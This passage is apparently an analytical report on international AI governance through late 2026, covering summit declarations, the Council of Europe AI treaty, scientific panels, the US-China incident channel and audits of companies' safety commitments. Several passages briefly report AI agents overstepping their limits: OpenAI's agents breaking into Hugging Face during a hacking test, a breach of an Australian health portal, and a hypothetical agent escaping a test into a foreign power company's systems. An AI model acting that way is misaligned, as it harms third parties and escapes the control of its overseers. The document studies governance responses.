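The US government did not publish a detailed objection, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry, and that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The two governments refused to sign for partly opposite reasons, since Britain thought the statement did not address security enough and the Trump administration disliked the idea of international rules altogether. Dario Amodei's complaint was closer to Britain's. He called the summit a missed opportunity because it gave too little attention to the risks of fast progress.

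A year later, both countries and China endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit. Its adopters declared that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity", according to the text printed in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, listed subjects including the democratisation of AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, and secure and trusted systems. Safety, which had been the reason for the Bletchley meeting, came under one of seven headings in New Delhi.

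Many headlines said 88 countries had backed the summit declaration, but Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) noted that two of the 88 were international organisations. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) put the total at more than 90 and described the principles as voluntary. The hosts left the number open until late. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft for member states, has nearly the same opening as the final text, but with a blank for the number of countries.

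The shift away from the Bletchley wording probably had more to do with the summits' hosts than with more developing countries joining. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley in 2023. Britain had wanted a summit on frontier risks, while France and India wanted investment and a larger role for countries without leading AI companies. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the New Delhi summit a "grand success" and cited more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment. The change of government in Washington made a return to the Bletchley wording even harder. Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

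G20 ministers endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* on 2 September 2026, so the principles are a better test of whether the July incident reversed this trend. The ministers aimed to apply each sector's existing rules where appropriate and to limit new regulation to gaps those rules cannot fill. They also wanted regulators to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". The accompanying ministerial statement covers public services, skills, copyright, technical standards and supply chains. Neither document mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control.

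The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described the principles as a call to avoid creating new regulators for AI. That goes further than the text, which favours existing frameworks but does not rule out a new body. The report also said that all G20 members had endorsed the principles. But the Trump administration declined to invite South Africa, a member, to G20 meetings this year, according to Business Standard's *G20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issue*. The report therefore probably meant all the members who were invited.

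Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said after the meeting that governments needed to prepare together for attacks by rogue AI models. The documents do not include her concern. This omission is fairly strong evidence that, at least at first, the incident changed what individual politicians said more than what governments could agree on. The omission could also be because officials had drafted much of the text before July, or because the principles concern emerging technologies in general.

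### Why "safe" and "beneficial" are easy to agree on

Hardly any government wants dangerous or useless AI, so governments can easily accept the words "safe" and "beneficial". In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) explained how people can accept a general principle without agreeing on what it entails in particular cases. Constitutions often work this way. Citizens who disagree about hate speech can all support freedom of expression and leave the disagreement to judges. International texts on AI have no judges to interpret them, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

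Three governments could agree that AI models must be safe and each mean something different by "safe". One might mean that a model must refuse to help build a biological weapon, another that it must not undermine the authority of the state, and the third that its maker must pay for any damage. A model could easily meet one of these conditions and fail the other two, and the governments would discover their disagreement only when one of them tried to block such a model.

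China's rules already require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which no American regulator would count as a safety requirement. The week China endorsed the Carolina Principles, a social media account affiliated with its state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, The Star reported. The account criticised Anthropic for denying China access to its most powerful models, a restriction Anthropic could describe as a safety measure.

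The G20 ministers supported secure and trustworthy models, and affirmed that consumers will decide through free competition which ones best meet their needs. Competition can help buyers find the chatbot that gives better travel advice, but they can't learn from it whether a model is trustworthy enough not to deceive its operators in rare circumstances. People who never bought the model could also suffer the consequences of such deception.

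Vague agreements have some uses. They give officials a reason to keep meeting, and campaigners can quote them when their government does nothing. Negotiators can also add detail later, as OECD ministers did with the shutdown mechanism. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to do the same for severe risks. Their lack of progress is a better reason for doubt than the vagueness of the Bletchley text, which was a first attempt.

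### What developing countries want

For many developing countries, beneficial AI means AI that they can afford, adapt and help to govern. In a speech published by the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres said that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" and that most developing nations were "left out in the cold". He warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many in New Delhi hoped that middle powers could help shape the technology and stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from taking most of the benefits. The article described the summit as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

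The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 show how the major powers compete for these countries' support. The United States led the first, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In it, the Assembly called on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and to help poorer countries gain access to the technology. China led the second, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. It included a call for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which Chinese diplomats could cite against American limits on chip exports. Each country supported the other's resolution. Both resolutions exclude military uses, which the Assembly took up separately that December.

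In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, UN members asked the secretary-general for options to finance AI capacity in developing countries through voluntary contributions. The compact also led to a new UN scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue in which every member state can take part. This matters to governments outside the G7 that don't host a frontier AI laboratory.

Wider access can conflict with safety as many researchers understand it. A ministry that wants to adapt a model to local languages will usually prefer one it can download and modify. But a developer cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, even if it turns out to be dangerous. Restricting access causes problems too. The Star reported that in June 2026 the United States temporarily barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for its European allies. A country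 without its own models could reasonably fear that international safety rules would make such interruptions permanent.

These interests do not rule out an agreement on catastrophic risk. Few developing countries would lose much directly if the leading companies delayed a dangerous training run. These countries would have more reason to object if a safety treaty also restricted chips or open models, unless it gave them something in return, such as reliable access to tested systems.

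### The one treaty

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement. They must also assess and reduce risks, and provide remedies for people whose rights a system has seriously affected. The treaty is mainly concerned with problems such as biased welfare algorithms, and would cover an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory mainly to the extent that it violated people's rights.

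Private companies were the hardest subject in the negotiations. The United States wanted each country to choose whether to cover them, while the EU wanted to cover them all. Under the compromise, all the treaty's obligations apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose, and must declare which it has chosen.

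The declarations so far take different approaches to private companies. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, records that Norway will apply the obligations to them. The EU will do so through its AI Act, for companies that market, supply or use AI systems in its territory. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. If the United States ever ratified, it could choose the same option as Ukraine and argue that a voluntary accord with its companies was enough.

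Three exclusions narrow the treaty further:

- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.
- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

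The research exemption matters most for frontier AI, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a hacking test. A government might argue that the exemption covered the test. Critics could reply that a hacking test with weak safeguards always had the potential to violate other people's privacy. Nobody has settled this, because the treaty is not in force.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty will enter into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Ten signed on the opening day, among them the United States, Britain and the EU, and the total had reached 21 when Albania signed 21 months later, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, which counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The Dutch treaty database listed no other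 ratifications as of 23 October.

If four more signatories had ratified the treaty on 24 October 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 February 2027, because it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

The delay has ordinary causes, such as parliamentary votes and legal reviews, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), published by the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The site also suggested a political cause, which is that the parties might gradually agree on stricter expectations than some governments had in mind when they signed. Once the treaty is in force, the parties will meet regularly to interpret it and monitor how it works, but they could not impose penalties.

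Portfolio drew on the work of Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that has so far served mainly to express support for a cause. States get credit for signing without having to change their laws at once. Signing still has a small legal effect, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a signatory from defeating a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

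So far the convention has produced slightly more international law than a declaration would have, but less than its supporters hoped. Ratification added little for companies in the EU because the AI Act already binds them. If Britain or Japan ratified the convention, that would be better evidence that it can change domestic rules, but neither had done so by late October.

### Red lines and the Miami summit

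As of early December 2026, no agreement had fully met the red lines campaign's demand for enforceable limits by the end of the year, though several met part of it. UNESCO's members rejected mass surveillance and social scoring but gave nobody the power to enforce this. Parties to the Council of Europe convention would have to consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but each would decide for itself. The ministers in Seoul planned to set thresholds for severe risks but did not agree on any. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, including social scoring, but it is the law of one bloc, and its bans mostly concern present harms.

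The closest that the two critical states, the United States and China, have come to a red line is an unwritten agreement. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this. Without a text, outsiders cannot know which decisions the two leaders meant, or whether a human who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds would count as taking part.

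G20 leaders will meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that Trump's family owns, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The summit is the last scheduled meeting of the year at which the leaders of most major AI powers could agree on a red line. But the Carolina Principles, which ministers have sent them for formal adoption, instead call on each country to develop its own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies.

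The leaders could add a passage on human control, and Virkkunen's remarks and the Shenzhen talks suggest some of them might want one. But their foreign ministers ended their meeting in Atlanta without a joint statement, mainly because of the war in Ukraine and other disputes unrelated to AI. Trump hosts the summit and has strong influence over any text.

Andy Burnham plans to present his own ideas there. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing" on AI, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The phrase suggests he does not expect every member to join. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies attended the launch of King Charles's Dumfries House Principles in London on 4 December. Those principles are not an agreement between governments, and their backers did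 not design them to shape regulation. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would be an intergovernmental agreement, which Britain intends to negotiate in 2027, after the campaign's deadline.

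## Scientific panels, UN talks and the US-China channel

Between summits, two international scientific panels assess AI for governments, diplomats discuss it regularly at the UN, and national public institutes test new models. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. None of these arrangements gives anyone the power to stop a developer. The institutes have the clearest record of influence, because they test models themselves and advise ministers directly. The US-China channel could prove more important, but by early December neither government seemed to have explained who would staff it or what would count as an incident.

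### Two scientific assessments

At Bletchley in November 2023, governments agreed to support a report on the science of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had the final say over its content. An interim version came out in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. Two short updates were added in autumn 2025 because the evidence was changing too fast for a yearly report. The report describes the evidence but does not recommend policies.

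Where its experts disagree, the report sets out the competing views without a vote on them. The 2025 edition says that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, others think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton could both find their views in that passage, which makes the report hard to dismiss as propaganda. But a minister who reads it does not learn how many experts hold each view. The AI Impacts surveys have the opposite weakness, since they count opinions but hardly explain them.

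The report gave governments a common description of the dangers but did not keep them focused on those dangers. The United States backed the first full edition but not the second. About two weeks after the second came out, governments meeting in New Delhi made safety one of seven headings.

UN members promised an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025, according to the panel. In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members proposed by Secretary-General António Guterres. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Standard reported that members serve for three years and are independent of any government, institution or company. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa.

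The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to The Standard, the panel found few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. It also covered AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, harm to users' mental health, and translation errors that can lead to wrong diagnoses. The panel attributed 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China. Most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so the panel may be many governments' main source of independent advice. Its fuller report is due in 2027, in time for a UN meeting in New York that May.

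The panel summarises existing research and cannot demand data from companies, so it will miss incidents that nobody has disclosed. Its members published their findings before anyone had disclosed OpenAI's June breach of the Australian health portal. They acknowledged that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Bengio's team had called this problem the "evidence dilemma" in the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

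### How the climate panel differs

The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 100 experts under one chair, with government-nominated advisers | 40 experts | 195 governments, with hundreds of volunteer authors |
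| Who approves the text | The experts | The experts | Governments, line by line for the main summaries |
| Frequency | Yearly, with occasional updates | Yearly, with briefs on urgent topics | A full assessment every five to seven years |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Climate change |
| Talks it informs | AI summits | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Negotiations under the UN climate convention |

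Governments approve IPCC findings line by line, which slows the work and lets a few objecting governments weaken a sentence. But a government that has approved a finding cannot easily dispute it later in negotiations. No government has approved the UN AI panel's findings. If the panel had needed every government's consent, the United States, which voted against appointing its members, could have blocked the central warning.

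The AI panels gave up some authority to publish faster, and they were probably right to. A seven-year assessment begun in 2019, when OpenAI's newest language model was GPT-2, would have come out in 2026.

The IPCC has no power over states either. It became influential because governments use its work in negotiations. Its first assessment came out in 1990, and two years later governments agreed on a climate convention under which they still meet every year. The UN's AI panel has no treaty negotiations to inform, which limits it more than its procedures do.

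Anyone can check the temperature records that climate scientists use, but companies hold much of the evidence about frontier AI models. The IPCC can therefore attach probabilities to many of its findings, and it uses "likely" only for a chance of at least 66%. The 2025 International AI Safety Report gave no probability for a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound basis for such a number.

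### Bengio as assessor and campaigner

Bengio leads one of the assessments and co-leads the other. He also signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the call to prohibit superintelligence. Canada and Germany are funding his non-profit, LawZero. Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN about five months before the General Assembly appointed her to the panel. The panel is meant to advise every government, and both of its co-chairs had recently campaigned for strict international rules.

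In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, reviewed the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, after errors were found in one of its reports. The reviewers warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt the IPCC's credibility. The risk is greater for the UN's AI panel, because researchers disagree more about the dangers of AI than about those of climate change. An official who wants to ignore the AI panel can point to the letters its co-chair has signed.

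People can also confuse the co-chair's opinions with the panel's. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a UN News article, took its headline phrase from an interview with Bengio, who said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but scientists can rarely give such a guarantee for any technology, and governments need to know how likely a catastrophe is. The panel itself was more measured. The Standard quoted it as concluding that AI has "enormous" potential benefits and that unchecked deployment presents "considerable risks".

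On the other hand, anyone qualified to lead such an assessment will have opinions about the subject. If governments had excluded everyone who signed a warning, they would have lost many of the field's most senior researchers, while LeCun, who has publicly called the fears exaggerated, would have remained eligible. Bengio also works with dozens of colleagues who can overrule him. The best evidence about his fairness is the text his team produced. The 2025 edition presents both his view and the view that loss of control is implausible, and it does not recommend a pause or a ban.

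His campaigning therefore seems to have damaged the appearance of the assessments more than their content. He could easily reduce the problem by signing no more open letters while he serves. The UN panel could also let members publish dissenting opinions, as judges do.

### Talks at the UN

Governments, companies, academics and campaigners met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, Rein Tammsaar and Egriselda López, co-chaired it. Tammsaar told UN News beforehand that AI could be "a great equalizer" for many countries, but that developing countries feared falling so far behind that they could never catch up. López described the Dialogue as the first UN platform for discussing how to govern AI.

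The Dialogue was meant for discussion and its main product was a summary by the co-chairs, so governments predictably left Geneva without new obligations. Its main achievement was broad attendance. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven international AI initiatives it examined outside the UN. Those countries can now question the leading AI powers in public, which may help a norm spread later.

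The Dialogue is poorly suited to emergencies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the first one closed, and governments will not hold the second until May 2027. Before the first meeting, Ressa said that only the UN could provide the multilateral solution AI needs, and asked, "will its Member States move?" There is little public sign that the meeting led them to act.

The Security Council can meet at short notice and can bind all UN members. It heard LeCun in December 2024 and Bengio in September 2025, so its members knew both sides of the scientific dispute when Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed them in September 2026. But the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council cannot impose a rule on frontier developers that either country opposes. The 2026 briefing is evidence that AI's dangers had reached the UN's most powerful body, but it created no obligations.

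In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials have stressed shared technology and help for developing countries more than limits on frontier models. They also say the UN should have a central role in governing AI. The proposal is formally compatible with that, but an organisation in Shanghai would give China more control over the agenda than it has at the UN. The organisation could win support by offering affordable access to AI, which is what many governments want most. The Trump administration is very unlikely to join, though, so the organisation would lack one of the two most important states.

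### The institutes that test models

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched an international network of such institutes in San Francisco. China is not a member. The institutes have tested some models together, partly to find out why two teams can get different results from the same model. This matters because a threshold for dangerous capabilities is of little use if each country measures those capabilities differently. Working together may also help testing become what Finnemore and Sikkink would call an internalised norm.

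The British institute's partners have also moved away from the word "safety". The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and six months later the institutes' international network adopted a name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science. The new names suited the Trump administration, and the United States remained a member. This was better for the network than keeping the old name and losing the country with the most advanced developers.

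The British institute can claim an unusually direct effect on politics, since Andy Burnham gave its private briefing as one of the reasons for his warning in November 2026. But it depends on access that it does not control. In 2026 the US government blocked its early access to new American models until October. Without early access, the institute can study a model only after release, when it is too late to recommend a delay. Its relatively large budget does not protect it against such a decision. The episode suggests that testing before release is not an established international norm. If it were, the US government would have been expected to justify withholding a model from a close ally.

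### The United States and China before September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement had no means of verification and probably required neither country to change its practice, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine launch a nuclear attack. But it was a clear statement about one specific decision, and both governments described it in nearly the same words in their published accounts of the meeting.

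They returned to the subject after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) argued that the visit had helped bring AI into more pragmatic strategic talks between the two countries. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from the Stanford forum DigiChina, specialists were less sure what the newly announced channels for dialogue would achieve.

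The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face incident. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Excluding them probably made agreement easier, but it also meant that China gained nothing on the AI issue where American policy hurts it most.

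By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington five days later, the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. CBS News reported that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### One agreement, two accounts

The two governments' official texts from September agree on the essentials. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists the dialogue and the channel seventh. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that describes the same two arrangements. The governments' accounts differed more as officials explained the purpose of the talks and, in November, what their leaders had agreed in Shenzhen.

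| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Agenda | Risks and benefits; later also testing before release and human judgment | Risks and benefits |
| Relation to global rules | Must not drift towards global governance | An "important pathway", with a central role for the UN |
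| Shenzhen, AI in general | "Minimum guardrails", which Trump did not define | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |
| Shenzhen, military AI | Humans must be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | No written statement |

The dispute over the name matters least. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but continued to use its own.

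The disagreement over global rules is more serious. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reported. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and repeated his government's support for UN-led governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two governments can warn each other about accidents without agreeing on global rules, but they would find it much harder to turn their private arrangement into a norm for other countries.

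Bessent has described the most ambitious agenda, suggesting that the talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His remarks are evidence of what Washington wanted, but China's public summary did not mention these topics, so Beijing may not have accepted them.

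### What would count as an incident

The channel's main weakness is that nobody has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify the threshold for an alert, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

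If an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and entered a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might suspect an attack. A quick call from Washington could reassure them, but only if the Americans already knew about the escape, thought it serious enough to report and could reach someone with the authority to respond. If the Chinese did not believe them, the call could look like an attempt to hide a real attack. Christopher LaRoche raised this kind of danger in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, arguing that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

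The July incident suggests that the first condition would be hard to meet. OpenAI noticed unusual activity six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, and the US government cannot warn China about something the company responsible has not noticed. A useful channel would therefore need domestic rules requiring developers to monitor their agents and report escapes quickly, but the White House accord contains only voluntary promises.

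Cold War experience is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that a channel can open before the two sides have fully defined what they must report. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and agreed only in 1971 on which nuclear accidents they had to report to each other at once. But a channel also depends on both sides answering, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In the September agreement, the two armed forces at least promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

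EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thought cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. He also warned that distrust could hold it back. By reporting a few minor incidents first, the two governments could test the channel before they needed it in a crisis.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. Xi said that their countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. His proposal covers both civilian and military AI and is close to what many of the researchers want, but the newspaper did not present it as something Trump had accepted.

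Bessent described the military understanding to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would require a person to take part when a drone chooses a target, while the second would let a commander approve an invasion and leave the choice of all targets to machines. Both rules cover more decisions than the Lima understanding did, but they only require humans to be "involved", which is weaker than the "control" agreed in Lima.

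Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He worried that without clear limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

Trump's comments on regulating AI were mixed. He told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This second-hand report from a financial news site needs confirmation. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cited a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. On the same trip, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. He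 also told them that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", VOA reported. These remarks are consistent if he would accept a few limits agreed privately with Xi but rejects any set by an international body. Smaller countries would then have no say in the rules and no reliable way to find out what they were.

The two countries continued to compete throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

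The exchange both governments had promised for November probably did not take place as a separate meeting. They had not announced a date by 17 November, EconoTimes reported, and they do not appear to have announced a session afterwards. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Officials may also have met privately. There is no public evidence that they worked through an agenda on risks and testing, if that is what the governments had promised.

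By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Monitoring would be difficult even with a written text. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight.

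## Whether signatories have kept their promises

AI companies have mostly kept their easier promises, such as describing what their models can do. Their record on security and outside testing is worse. By July 2026 four of the leading developers had also weakened or dropped their most demanding promise, to stop work if a model became too dangerous. These judgements are based largely on what the companies publish about themselves. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators see more, but on terms largely set by the two companies.

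### From a promise to a score

In July 2023, soon after the extinction statement, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, to label AI-generated images and sound, and to report their models' abilities and limits. They said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

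*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

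Deciding whether a company has kept a promise can take a lot of judgement. For example, companies promised to "empower" trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse of a company's products, but the White House text does not explain what empowering a team means. Wang and colleagues passed a company if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Two of the researchers searched the documents separately, and each gave the company a 1 or a 0.

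Google passed this indicator because its trust and safety staff review products before launch, and the start-up Inflection passed because its safety team has the power to block malicious users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all failed. Anthropic had written that speeding up safety work was a goal of the whole company, but the researchers found nothing about the powers of a particular team. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Anthropic would have tied with OpenAI for first place if it had passed this one.

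The two scorers agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the other 117 with their colleagues. That level of agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each passed half the companies at random would agree about half the time.

Other choices changed the results more. Companies whose models do not produce images or sound received full marks for labelling such content. Inflection's 37% includes four of these automatic points, and its score would fall to 27% if those indicators were excluded. In the study's text, Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets no points for protecting model weights, but in the table of scores it gets full marks. That difference alone moves the average for all 16 companies on this commitment from 17% to 23%. Both averages are low, so the finding that companies disclosed little about security still holds.

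Some companies had published more favourable accounts of their own conduct. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by releasing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that was not already public. A reader could reasonably side with Meta, since the original promise does not clearly exclude public information. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

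Passing an indicator also does not show that the promise changed a company's behavior. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done so anyway to attract customers, so this is not evidence of a norm. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator on sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. This is better evidence that promises mattered, since companies have less commercial reason to show unreleased models to officials.

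### The Seoul commitments and later audits

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made more demanding promises, known as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a framework explaining how it would respond. If safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

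*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, had not published a framework. This is the clearest broken promise in any of the audits, because anyone can check whether a signatory has published one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. A company that copied the best practice from every competitor would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Companies could therefore do much better using only methods that one of them already uses, even if nuclear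 power's standards are too strict for a young industry. The paper also found the wording so vague in places that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its word.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct more broadly. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company received more than a D+ for its plans to deal with existential risk.

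The Index also reports that Z.ai, which signed at the Seoul summit under its former name, Zhipu, still had no published framework two years later. The reviewers told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

Companies have some grounds to question the institute's neutrality. It organised the 2023 pause letter, and two of its 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed its *Statement on Superintelligence* and whether the company answered its survey. The panel includes Stuart Russell, who signed both the letter and the statement, and Sneha Revanur, whose organisation, Encode, helped with "Pacing the Frontier". However, two indicators out of 37 cannot explain the gap between a C+ and an F, and the panel also includes academics who are not known mainly as campaigners.

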